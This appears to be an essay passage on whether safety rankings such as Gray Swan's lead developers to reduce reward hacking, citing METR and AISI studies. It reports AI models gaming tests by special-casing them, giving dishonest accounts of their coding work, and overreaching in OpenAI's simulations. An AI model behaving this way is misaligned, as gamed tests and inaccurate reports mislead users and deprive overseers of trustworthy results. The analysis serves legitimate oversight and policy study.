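Developers want returning customers as well as high scores on capability tests. METR argued in 2025 that reward hacking clearly hurts users, and therefore developers' profits, so developers have some incentive to fix it. Anthropic, for example, advertised Opus 4.8's more truthful reports on coding work, and it accepted a lower Vending-Bench 2 result after removing training that had contributed to dishonesty.

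But this incentive already existed when several developers released models that cheated. METR took the fact that the cheating persisted as a sign that it might be hard to fix. Customers may also be slow to notice cheating. A deleted file is obvious, but a program that passes its tests by special-casing them can look finished for months.

Safety rankings could help by letting buyers see the fault before they pay, but only if developers can improve their position without waiting for a more capable model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* provides some evidence that they can. In its hacking tests, cheating neither rose nor fell consistently with capability, and AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, shape the behaviour substantially. This also makes it less likely that capability alone explains the large differences between developers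 in Gray Swan's results. AISI cautions that robustly training the behaviour away may not be easy, since developers have known about it for more than a year.

Kalai and colleagues' reasoning implies, though, that a separate ranking for cheating would have little influence compared with the main benchmarks. Deducting points for cheating on the main coding tests would probably help more, since buyers comparing coding agents are likely to look at the coding score first.

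No published evidence yet shows that a ranking caused a developer to add an alignment stage. Gray Swan's public ranking can't have influenced the models at the top of it, because they were already on sale when it appeared on 1 December 2026. Several developers also pay Gray Swan for private tests, and poor results in those tests might have prompted earlier repairs, but neither Gray Swan nor the developers have described such a case.

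METR's report on Sol is a more plausible influence because it came out ten weeks before GPT-6 Astra, which misbehaved much less in most of OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI had found Sol's overreach in its own simulations and had already made it a research priority. It then strengthened its alignment training in response to the Hugging Face incident. METR's result may have added to the pressure, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was decisive.

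The developers at the bottom of Gray Swan's table will provide a better test. Google or xAI could provide the first clear case of a ranking prompting extra training if it soon updates a low-ranked model on the same base and the cheating rate falls sharply on the same private tasks. The developer would also have to name an added training stage and cite the ranking as a reason. A lower rate in an entirely new model would be much weaker evidence, because so many other things would have changed.
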